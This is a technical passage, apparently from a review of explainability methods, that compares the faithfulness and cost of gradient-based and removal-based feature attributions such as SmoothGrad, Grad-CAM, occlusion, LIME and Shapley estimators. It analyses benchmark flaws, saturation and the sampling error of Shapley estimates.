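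These scores may not measure faithfulness, because the right answers come from the formula rather than the network. On the nonlinear tasks, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training data even though Katakam had added random noise to the labels, so it must have memorised some of that noise. It may have used irrelevant features to do this. If it did, a faithful explanation would include those features, and the test would count that as a mistake.

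AGOP-IxG has an advantage here because it filters out rare responses. Suppose a model's derivative for feature 1 is always 1, and its derivative for feature 2 is 0.4 on 3% of inputs and zero on the rest. On one of those 3%, the filter cuts the second entry of the gradient from 0.4 to about 0.01. If the response is noise, the explanation looks cleaner. But the model did respond to feature 2 on that input, and someone checking that decision would want the explanation to show it.

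The reference answers also give gradient-based methods an advantage. For the nonlinear tasks, Katakam calculated them by applying gradient times input to the formula. For one of the formulas, x₀x₁ + x₂, at (1, 1, 0.8) with a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives (1, 1, 0.8), which ranks x₂ last, while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), which rank it first. SHAP could therefore score lower here for estimating Shapley values correctly.

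Katakam also ran remove-and-retrain on two real datasets, one about income and one about credit-card defaults. The areas under the accuracy curves, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on income and from 0.374 to 0.383 on defaults. Gradient times input ranked second of five on income and last on defaults, while AGOP-IxG ranked last on income and third on defaults.

These near-ties are weak evidence that the methods are equally faithful. Katakam averaged the attributions into one ranking per dataset, which removes most differences between individual explanations. On the income data, removing the top 5% to 10% of features raised accuracy slightly for four of the five methods, probably because the remaining features carried the same information.

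*GraphFramEx* (2022), by Amara, Ying and colleagues, shows how easy a synthetic test can be. It compared methods for explaining how graph networks classify nodes. On the simple synthetic graphs then in common use, personalised PageRank performed best and took the least time. PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk from the explained node would visit them. It never runs the network, so it would give the same explanation for a network with random weights. It can do well only when the graph's structure is enough to identify the right explanation. On more complex graphs with informative node features, gradient methods did best.

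### Image classifiers: a tie on localisation

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, testing 13 methods on eight image classifiers and 1,000 photographs. They conclude that slow methods bring little practical gain, and caption their plot of time against score "Cost buys no fidelity". But the score measures localisation, meaning whether an explanation points at the object in the photograph.

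The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. It is the only localisation test they ran on all 13 methods. The table shows their results for seven of the methods, averaged over the eight classifiers. It also includes their *faithfulness estimate*, which measures how well the scores of successive groups of pixels match the effect of covering them.

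| Method | Time (ms) | Pointing game | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Gradient | 31.9 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 479.6 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| RISE | 669.9 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 1,488.1 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM match LIME on localisation in about a fiftieth of the time, so some methods are both fast and high-scoring if localisation is the goal. But localisation doesn't measure faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on the background, such as the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly.

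As the last column shows, the methods rank differently depending on the metric. Of the 11 methods that run on all eight classifiers, the plain gradient has the highest average faithfulness estimate but ranks second to last on the pointing game. SmoothGrad and LIME do well on the pointing game but have negative faithfulness estimates. These estimates are only suggestive, because the differences between methods are not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.055).

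The pointing game is easy even as a test of localisation, because the objects are large and usually central. A random pixel lands in the box about 60% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use a stricter main measure of localisation: the share of an explanation's total score that lies inside the object's exact outline. On three classifiers, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game but between 0.51 and 0.60 on the stricter measure. They ran the stricter test only on gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family, so the results don't show whether the slow methods would have scored higher.

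### A faithfulness test that could not separate the methods

The benchmark also includes faithfulness correlation, which the researchers calculated for each image from 20 random sets of 224 pixels. Every method's average on each classifier was between −0.072 and 0.085. A Friedman test, which compares how the methods rank on each classifier, gave p = 0.57, meaning that differences at least this large would occur 57% of the time if all the methods were equally good.

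The methods may still differ in faithfulness. Each set covers less than half a percent of the image, so the output probably changes very little. The correlation across twenty pairs of unrelated numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. The correlations for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance alone would produce.

The researchers also took the absolute value of every score before testing, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. Integrated gradients and LIME both produce signed scores, so this step discards information that the test depends on. The benchmark leaves open how faithful the methods are, though using signed scores, more sets and more pixels per set might reveal differences between them.

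### Timings that cannot be right about the method

SmoothGrad took 20.9 milliseconds and the plain gradient took 31.9, even though SmoothGrad computes several gradients per image. Gradient times input took 22.1 milliseconds, though it needs one more multiplication per pixel than the plain gradient. VarGrad computes the same kind of noisy gradients as SmoothGrad but takes their variance instead of their mean, and it took 40.4 milliseconds.

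Something other than the methods must explain these differences. The time recorded for the first method in a run may include preparing the GPU, or the code may have handled batches differently. The paper doesn't give SmoothGrad's number of noisy copies, so readers can't calculate how many passes it needs. SmoothGrad would dominate the plain gradient on a plot of localisation against these times, but both would be on the frontier if the plot used passes instead.

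The large differences are more trustworthy. Occlusion took 11 seconds, over 300 times as long as the gradient, and a warm-up effect is unlikely to explain that. Occlusion's exact position still depends on settings such as the size of the covered patch and how far it moves at each step.

The ranking of methods also varied between classifiers, with an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings for two classifiers. Grad-CAM was the best or joint best localiser on five of the eight classifiers but scored 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, slightly worse than a random pixel. That network uses linear attention, a faster form of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of an image. SmoothGrad, which also needs little compute, scored 0.92 on the same network, so testing only Grad-CAM would have wrongly suggested that no such method did well there.

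### Delivery routes: a tie without a slow competitor

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) compared gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on six networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. The test alters the customer with the highest score and checks whether the network chooses a different next stop. With gradients, the next stop changed at 46% to 52% of steps. Averaged over the networks, the three methods were within two percentage points of each other.

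Afifi doesn't report how long the explanations took, but the additional gradients that integrated gradients computes bought almost nothing on this test.

The methods still attributed the same decisions to different features. For one type of network, gradients assigned about 60% of the total score to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned over 40% to delivery time windows. The test alters all of a customer's features together, so it can't show which attribution is right. A dispatcher asking whether a late delivery window caused a detour would get a different answer from each method.

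Afifi did not test occlusion, LIME or a Shapley estimator. The tie is good evidence that integrated gradients is not worth the extra computation for finding the most important customer, but a slower method of another kind might have scored much higher. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether any of the methods tested is both fast and highly faithful.

### What could explain the pattern

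| Comparison | Low-cost method | Slower method | Test | Target region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, ETTh1 | Gradient | Occlusion | Removal | Empty |
| Decision models, ordinary text | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP | Removal | Empty |
| Decision models, either/or rules | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP | Planted words | Empty |
| Decision models, single-word and "both" rules | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP | Planted words | Occupied |
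| Synthetic tables | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | Agreement with formula | Occupied |
| Simple synthetic graphs | PageRank | Learned explainers | Fidelity | Occupied, but PageRank ignores the model |
| Images, localisation | SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM | LIME, occlusion | Pointing game | Occupied for localisation only |
| Images, faithfulness | All gradient methods | LIME, occlusion | Faithfulness correlation | Undecidable |
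| Real tables | Gradient times input | SHAP | Remove-and-retrain | Undecidable |
| Delivery routes | Gradient, DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Changed decision | Undecidable |

The choice of test could explain much of the disagreement. The gaps on real data come from tests that remove inputs from individual examples and measure the model's response. The ties come from tests that use only the top pixel, alter one customer's whole record, or average thousands of explanations into one ranking. These coarser tests could miss a real difference in faithfulness. The removal tests may exaggerate the difference, since occlusion and Shapley estimators also work by removing inputs.

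The type of slow method matters too. Integrated gradients was level with a single gradient on the delivery routes and on Katakam's nonlinear tasks, and nearly level on the planted pulses. Occlusion and KernelSHAP, which did better than the fast methods in the studies that found gaps, use their computation to run the model with inputs missing. The evidence that extra computation improves faithfulness is therefore weaker for computing more gradients than for testing more altered inputs.

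Results also depend on the model. Closed gates block gradients in the time-series forecaster, and linear attention makes Grad-CAM fail in some image classifiers. The number of features affects how much compute a method needs, which is why occlusion looks better with seven channels than with 21.

Redundancy is the best-supported explanation because Delaunay's planted rules vary it while keeping the models, explainers and budgets the same. Leave-one-out found nearly every trigger when one word mattered or when both were necessary, but missed about a third when any one of several words was enough. There may therefore be no gap on tasks with little redundancy, and the same low-compute method can fail on a text that repeats its evidence.

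## Why one gradient often misranks features

Leave-one-out fails when several features carry the same evidence, as Delaunay's planted rules showed. A gradient fails in that situation too. It also fails in some situations where leave-one-out succeeds, because it measures the effect of tiny changes at one point, while removing a feature is a large change.

### Saturation

A function is saturated at an input if it has levelled off there, so that small changes to the features barely change the output. Sarpong and Commey give the one-feature example 1 − e^(−5x), with the input at x = 1 and the baseline at 0. The output is 0.993 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and the feature accounts for the whole difference. But the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input also gives the feature a score of 0.034. The derivative predicts the effect of a change of 0.01 to within 3%, but it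 underestimates the effect of setting the feature to its baseline by a factor of nearly 30.

If a second feature y contributes 0.1·y, with y = 1, gradient times input gives y a score of 0.1 and ranks it above x. Leave-one-out scores x at 0.993 and y at 0.1, which ranks them correctly.

The three-feature example combines saturation with redundancy. This table follows its first term, min(1, 1.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂), as all three features grow together from the baseline to the input:

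| Value of every feature | 1.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂ | First term | Derivative for x₁ and for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first term rises only in the first third of the path. At the input, the sum is 3 and the cap is 1, so the term is flat and its derivative is 0. The backward pass multiplies by that 0, which leaves x₁ and x₂ with no attribution. The third feature affects the output separately, so it still gets 0.2. Leave-one-out also fails here, because either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough to reach the cap.

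Saturation is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gave Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, 30 photographs and gradually brightened each one from black to its normal intensity. The top class's score levelled off for all 30, usually at about 20% of normal intensity. Activations inside the network also levelled off, so the final softmax is not the only cause.

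A network gave one photograph a score of 0.994 for "reflex camera", yet most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997. In a test on 150 images, removing the top 10% of pixels lowered the score more when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients than when they were ranked by the plain gradient.

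Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that features saturate once the network has learned them well, because a typical input is then far from the decision boundary. If they are right, a gradient is least useful for the network's most confident predictions.

Language models have flat regions too. According to *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a word can have a gradient near zero even though changing the word would alter the prediction. Integrated gradients can also fail if the integration path stays in flat regions and misses the place where the output changes.

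How badly a gradient misranks components can depend on the task. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) ranked the internal components of transformers by gradient and compared that ranking with the effect of disabling each component. The rank correlation was 0.72 on a reversal task but only 0.27 on a sorting task.

### No single point works for every function

Since the example is flat at the input, an obvious remedy is to take the gradient somewhere else. Taking it at the baseline gave the right ranking earlier, but the same remedy fails on a second function:

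g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + 0.2·x₃

The first term of g stays at 0 until x₁ and x₂ add up to more than 1.5, so it is positive only when both features are present. At (1, 1, 1) this term equals 0.5 and g equals 0.7. The original function f is flat near the input, whereas g is flat near the baseline except in x₃.

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the baseline | (1.5, 1.5, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) |
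| Gradient halfway | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) |
| Gradient at the input | (0, 0, 0.2) | (1, 1, 0.2) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.2) |

A gradient ranks the features of f correctly only at points where x₁ + x₂ is below 2/3, and the features of g only where the sum is above 1.5. The gradient halfway along the path misranks both. Since no point meets both conditions, no explainer that takes one gradient at a fixed point can rank the features of both functions correctly.

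Leave-one-out gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) for g, which is the right order, because g needs both features. It succeeded on Delaunay's "both words" rules for the same reason.

Using several gradients along the path can rank the features of both f and g correctly. Integrated gradients with three steps, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the path, gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) for f and (0.33, 0.33, 0.2) for g, but takes nine passes instead of three. Two gradients, one at each end of the path, would also rank both correctly, but they would miss an increase that occurs only in the middle.

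### Linear models

For a linear model, the gradient is the same at every input. If the output is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and the baseline is zero, gradient times input gives each feature the score wᵢxᵢ. Removing any set of features lowers the output by exactly the sum of their scores. Leave-one-out, exact Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the same scores.

One gradient is therefore enough for a perfect attribution, so a method can be highly faithful with little compute. More generally, if the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the output change it predicts for an input change of length d is off by at most βd²/2. A gradient can be reliable even for large changes if the model is close to linear between the input and the baseline.

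Even a linear model can have two defensible feature rankings. For the model 100·a + b at a = 0.01 and b = 5, the gradient is (100, 1), which ranks a first, while gradient times input is (1, 5), which ranks b first. Feature b matters more if we set features to zero, but a matters 100 times as much if we add equal amounts of noise to each.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. If the deletion test replaces features with zero, then gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all get the best possible score. If it adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best.

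### Explainers as simple models of a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of these disagreements. They show that eight common explainers all fit a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input, meaning a random distribution of altered inputs. The scores are the coefficients of the linear model L that minimises

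E[loss(f, L)] over altered inputs drawn from the neighbourhood

The explainers differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which compares either outputs or gradients. Seven of the eight have already come up:

| Explainer | Neighbourhood | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus noise of a fixed size | Gradients |
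| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Leave-one-out | One feature removed | Changes in output |
| LIME | Random sets removed, with more weight on small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets removed, with more weight on very small and very large sets | Outputs |

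A linear model can't match a curved function everywhere. Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can have over the whole input space. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by taking the input where the explanation does worst and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it.

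In the three-feature example, the gradient at the input gives the linear model 1 + 0.2·x₃. This model is exact wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 2/3, which includes every input with one feature removed, but it is off by 1 at the baseline. The gradient at the baseline gives 1.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂ + 0.2·x₃, which is exact at the baseline and off by 2 at the input. When the features range from 0 to 1, every linear model is off by at least 1/3 somewhere. The model that achieves this minimum has coefficients 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which are also the Shapley values.

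The theorem shows that "the most faithful explainer" has no meaning until someone specifies which changes to the input matter. However, the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, and the theorem does not link failure to using little compute. It is also trivial for a linear model, where d is zero.

Some methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, are outside the framework. DeepLIFT uses a modified backward rule, and its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast method of this kind that does well on removals.

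### Do removal tests favour removal methods?

Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP fit their scores to inputs with features missing, and removal tests evaluate them on the same kind of input. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that such tests can measure how similar an explainer is to the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which concerns satellite and aerial images, adds that the tests have the same weaknesses as removal explainers because both alter the input.

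Han and colleagues tested the effect directly. They trained small networks to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest. If an explainer is good, altering those features should hardly affect the output. The researchers ran two tests on the same networks and explanations. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added noise instead.

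Gradient times input was among the best methods here at predicting the effects of removing features, even though it uses a single gradient. The linear exception seems to apply, since these networks were probably close to linear. A plain linear regression had only 19% more error than the network with three hidden layers.

One interpretation of the advantage of removal methods is that removal tests measure the right thing. People who ask how much a feature contributed usually want to know what the output would have been without it. An applicant refused a loan wants to know the effect of clearing a debt, and the effect of repaying one dollar is a poor substitute. In the three-feature example, the gradient's scores imply that removing x₁ and x₂ together would change nothing, but the output falls by 1. A test more favorable to gradients would hide this error about the model.

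Part of the gap may instead come from matching the method to the test. Picard and colleagues ran deletion on more than 15 explainers for ResNet50, a common image classifier, and varied what replaced the deleted pixels, using options such as zeros, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the explainers changed considerably, even though the classifier stayed the same. Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Their stability may therefore reflect how the classifier handles such images.

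Both readings are partly right. Saturation makes the gradient inaccurate for large changes, so some gap should remain under any test that makes such changes. The planted-pulse experiment in the time-series study supports this, because it scored explainers without removing anything and occlusion still beat the gradient. But occlusion's lead there was small, and a single removal test can't show how much of the gap comes from the similarity between occlusion and the test.

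A fairer comparison would grade each explainer on replacements it did not use. If occlusion with grey patches still wins when the test fills patches with blur or shuffled pixels, its win is less likely to come from using the same replacement as the test. Realistic replacements can also bias the test, however. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Software that fills the deleted background with plausible scenery will put the snow back, so an explainer that correctly highlighted the snow would get no credit. For similar reasons, Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat removal scores as complementary evidence.

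### Noisy gradients

Saturation makes gradients too small, and ReLUs can make them erratic. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 10, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. Just above 10, it gives a score of about 10, although the output has hardly changed. In a large network, a slight change to an image can cross many borders at once.

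A smooth function can have the same problem. The function x + 0.001·sin(3000x) is always within 0.001 of x, so removing the feature by changing x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by about 1. But its derivative ranges from −2 to 4, depending on the exact value of x.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limitation is general. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some predictions the model might make on other inputs. A gradient is informative for linear functions but completely uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions within some small distance of a linear one, because altering a function only in a tiny area around a point can change the gradient there. Limiting how fast gradients can change makes them informative again.

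The theorem concerns what a user can conclude from knowing only which class of functions the model belongs to, so it doesn't show that trained networks behave this badly. It also isn't a reason to spend more computation, because Günther and colleagues prove that exact SHAP values are uninformative too if the model can be a decision tree of any depth.

Averaging gradients over examples can reduce the noise. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) computed gradients for three attention heads, the parts of a translation model that direct information between words, while varying each head's setting from 0.01 to 0.99. The gradients changed sign within this range for individual examples, but followed a consistent trend when accumulated over examples. The accumulated gradients help rank the heads overall, but they don't explain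 any one translation.

SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over noisy copies of one input. With enough copies, it would recover the slope of 1 in the sine example, but it would not fix saturation. If the noise in the three-feature example has a standard deviation of 0.2, only about one copy in a million falls far enough for x₁ and x₂ to have any gradient, so SmoothGrad also gives (0, 0, 0.2).

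### Smoothing and the explanation gap

Researchers disagree about whether rapid variation between nearby pixels in a gradient is an error. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) treats it as an artefact and reports that filtering it out makes gradient methods competitive with slower, more accurate ones. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that the variation reflects the network's reliance on fine detail, so smoothing it away makes an explanation less faithful.

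These positions are compatible because a network can be sensitive to fine detail at one input even though that sensitivity poorly predicts how its output changes when a whole object disappears.

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat a smoothed explanation as the exact gradient of a different, smoother model, which they call a surrogate. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the training data:

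gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Here f is the network and f̃ is the surrogate. Usually nobody has access to the surrogate, so they measure a stand-in. They split each heatmap into spatial frequencies, where broad patches have low frequencies and pixel-level grain has high ones. If S(ω) is the share of the heatmap's power at frequency ω, then

expected frequency = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω

measured gap = |expected frequency of the plain gradient − expected frequency of the explanation|

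The table shows their measured gaps as a percentage of the plain gradient's expected frequency. The first two columns are for a simple convolutional network, first with ReLUs and then with a smoother activation function. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer.

| Explainer | Simple network, ReLU | Simple network, smoother activation | ResNet50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
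| DeepLIFT | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 2% | 1% | 4% | under 1% |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 2% | 6% | under 1% |
| Grad-CAM | 25% | 12% | 49% | 18% |

SmoothGrad has a large effect for the simple ReLU network and almost none for the transformer. Changing the activation function roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, from 0.390 to 0.202 on the paper's scale, giving a smoother explanation with no gap.

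But this requires training a different network, so it can't improve explanations of an existing one. To keep the simple networks comparable, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed accuracy, 60% on the 224-pixel images. Without that limit, smoother activations reduced validation accuracy. The theory also predicts grainier gradients with ReLU than with GELU, a smoother activation, but the reverse was true in a vision transformer.

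A larger problem is that the gap measures distance from the plain gradient, so the gradient always scores zero, even when it is misleading. In the three-feature example, the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) correctly predict the effect of removing x₁ and x₂ together, but they look less faithful than the gradient (0, 0, 0.2) on this measure because their squared distance from it is 0.5.

The stand-in is weaker still because it compares only one number per heatmap. Moving a heatmap ten pixels to the left barely changes its expected frequency but assigns the credit to different pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage. It helps when measuring how fine-grained a heatmap is, but a faithful attribution has to put the scores in the right place. The results are best read as showing how much each method smooths the gradient.

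### What coarse maps discard

Grad-CAM had the largest measured gap on both ResNet50 and the transformer. We can't tell from this gap whether its maps are wrong, but we can see what information Grad-CAM loses by looking at how it computes them.

The most visible loss is spatial detail. On a 224-by-224 image, a 14-by-14 map has only one score for every 256 pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the image makes it look finer without adding information. Cells also don't correspond neatly to the pixels beneath them, because each activation in a late layer depends on a wider area of the image. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that researchers conventionally use the last convolutional layer as a compromise between spatial detail and high-level meaning.

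Grad-CAM also loses information by averaging the gradient over each feature map. Suppose a map has activations of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and the gradient of the class score is +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Multiplying activation by gradient in each cell gives contributions of 2 and −1. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient to 0, so this map adds nothing to the heatmap on either side.

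Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, so a region that counts against the class looks the same as one that has no effect. A doctor who wants to know why a scan got a low score for a disease could not see which areas lowered the score.

These losses matter less if the question is also coarse. An explanation with 196 cells is more than enough to show which quarter of a photograph a classifier relied on, but it may be too coarse to show whether the classifier read a small label in the corner of an X-ray.

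## Why accurate attributions can need many model evaluations

Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley estimators avoid some errors of a single gradient by running the model with features missing. But each run returns only one number, and an attribution needs a score for each of the n features. The number of runs needed for an accurate attribution depends on what the user can assume about the model.

### Counting the unknowns

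Suppose a user can run the model but cannot see its weights or gradients (black-box access). Suppose also that the model is additive, so each feature adds a fixed amount to the baseline output regardless of the other features. Each run then gives one linear equation in the n unknown scores. With fewer than n equations, more than one set of scores always fits the observed outputs.

Suppose an additive model has three features and a baseline output of 0. The full input gives 1.2 and the first feature alone gives 1. The other two features together contribute the remaining 0.2, but attributions of (1, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0, 0.2) fit both runs equally well. A third run, with only the last feature present, determines how the 0.2 is divided. Gradient methods don't need a separate run for each feature because one backward pass returns all the derivatives.

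Interactions add more unknowns. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ each add 1 alone, but together they also add only 1, so a term for the pair has to subtract 1. With 100 features, allowing one such term for every pair raises the number of unknowns from 100 to 5,050. Allowing interactions among any number of features raises it to 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10³⁰.

With no restriction on interactions, exact Shapley values require a run for every coalition. If a coalition of s features is missing, its output could be higher by δ without contradicting any other run. That would raise the Shapley value of each of its members by

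(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! · δ

In the running example, suppose nobody ran the model on the coalition of x₁ and x₂, for which the output is 1. If that output were 1.6 instead, the scores of x₁ and x₂ would each rise by 0.1, and the score of x₃ would fall from 0.2 to 0.

Most coalitions matter far less when there are many features. With 100 features, the factor in front of δ is 1/100 for a coalition of one feature but about 2 × 10⁻³¹ for a coalition of 50. An estimator can therefore skip nearly all the middle-sized coalitions and still come close to the exact attribution, provided the outputs it didn't observe are not enormous.

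Bounding the relative error is much harder. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) considers estimates that must be within a constant factor of every Shapley value. Some models might output 0 for every coalition except possibly one. Without an exception, all the Shapley values are 0 and the estimates must be too, but with one, some estimates must be nonzero. The user therefore has to look for the exception, which with black-box access means trying the coalitions one by one. If that coalition contains 50 of 100 features and outputs 1, an estimate of 0 for each Shapley value would be wrong by only about 10⁻³¹.

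### When fewer runs are enough

If the model has interactions between pairs but no larger ones, 2n + 2 runs give exact Shapley values, despite the thousands of unknowns. Each value is the average of two effects, adding the feature to the baseline and removing it from the full input:

φᵢ = ½ · (v(i alone) − v(none)) + ½ · (v(all) − v(all except i))

The effect of adding a feature alone to the baseline leaves out its interactions with other features, while the effect of removing it from the full input includes them in full. The Shapley value gives each feature in an interacting pair half of the interaction, so averaging the two effects gives the Shapley values when features interact only in pairs. In the running example, the effects are (1, 1, 0.2) for adding and (0, 0, 0.2) for removing, which average to the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). With 100 features, this method takes 202 model runs.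 It fails for interactions among three features, because each feature should get a third of the interaction but the average gives it half.

Sparsity, meaning that only a few features matter, can help even more. If exactly one of 100 features affects the output, seven runs can identify it. The features are numbered from 0 to 99 in binary, and each run keeps only the features with a 1 in a different digit. Writing 1 for that digit if the output changes and 0 if it doesn't gives the feature's number. But if features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, like x₁ and x₂, this method wrongly identifies feature 3.

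Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, use a more robust method called Harmonica. It runs the model on random coalitions and fits a sum of candidate terms, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Apart from smaller factors, the number of runs it needs grows as

s²/ε · log(number of candidate terms)

where s limits the total size of the coefficients and ε is the allowed error. Going from 100 features to 1,000, with all pairs as candidates, multiplies the number of terms by 99 but the logarithm by only about 1.5. The guarantee holds only if a sum of this kind fits the model well.

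Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) restrict the explanation instead of the model, looking for the best linear explanation that uses at most k features. They prove that a number of model evaluations polynomial in k, 1/ε and log n is enough to approximate it. The result holds for any model, but the best five-feature explanation of a model that relies on fifty features may still be poor.

### Sampling error

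Without such restrictions, the usual approach is to sample. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect over orders, so one can estimate it by averaging the effect over m random orders. If the effect has standard deviation σ across orders, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√m.

In the running example, x₁ adds 1 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard error over m sampled orders is 0.5/√m. The standard error is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000, so each extra digit of precision takes 100 times as many orders. The third feature adds 0.2 in every order, so a single order gives its exact value. Sampling error depends on how much a feature's effect varies with which other features are present, not on the feature's importance.

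Such a small example doesn't need sampling. With 100 features, each order requires 99 new runs, plus two runs that all orders share, one on the baseline and one on the full input. If the standard deviation is again 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 takes up to 9,902 runs, and one of 0.005 takes up to 990,002.

Finding the top features can take far fewer model runs than scoring them accurately. With nine random orders, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃ about 96% of the time, even though the standard error for x₁ is still 0.17.

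A user can also choose the number of orders in advance to guarantee a given precision. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) notes that a number of orders proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² keeps the error of one value below ε with probability 1 − δ. If every effect lies between 0 and 1, the standard inequality behind this result requires 738 orders for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability. Guaranteeing this for all 100 features at once requires 1,659 orders, or about 164,000 runs. *Adalina* (2026) gives an algorithm whose number of runs grows as n·log(1/δ)/ε², without the additional log n that comes from guaranteeing each feature separately.

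These guarantees require some knowledge of the model. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives bounds for cases where one knows the variance or range of the effects. Estimating the variance from the sample can fail badly if a feature matters only in rare combinations. Suppose a feature adds 1 in one of every 1,000 orders and 0 in the rest. A sample of 100 orders has a 90% chance of missing that effect, and the estimated standard error would then be zero.

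### Accuracy against budget

*Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) measures how quickly estimates improve with more evaluations. It explains the value of a forecast-then-optimise system's decisions, so it doesn't test attributions of neural-network outputs. Its eight feature groups form 256 coalitions, few enough to compute exact values for comparison. The researchers ran KernelSHAP and a method that samples random orders of the groups at budgets of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 192 evaluations, with 50 random seeds each.

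KernelSHAP improved smoothly as the budget grew. At a budget of 128, half the coalitions, it always identified the top group, and its rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the exact ranking was 0.946, or less than one misordered pair out of 28 on average. Sampling orders recovered the ranking well at a budget of 16.

The budgets of 16 for sampling and 128 for KernelSHAP don't seem to use the same unit. Sixteen coalitions are 6% of the 256 possible, yet sampling took 32.5% of the exact method's running time. That time would make sense if sampling's budget counts whole orders of the eight groups, because sixteen random orders include about 83 different coalitions on average, which is 32.5% of 256. If so, sampling used about two thirds as many evaluations as KernelSHAP, rather than an eighth. Rundel and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every estimator in their comparison the same number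 of evaluations.

We also can't infer much from these reductions about larger problems. Evaluating half the coalitions is practical with eight groups, but with 100 features, even a billionth of the coalitions would require about 10²¹ model runs.

### Hardness results

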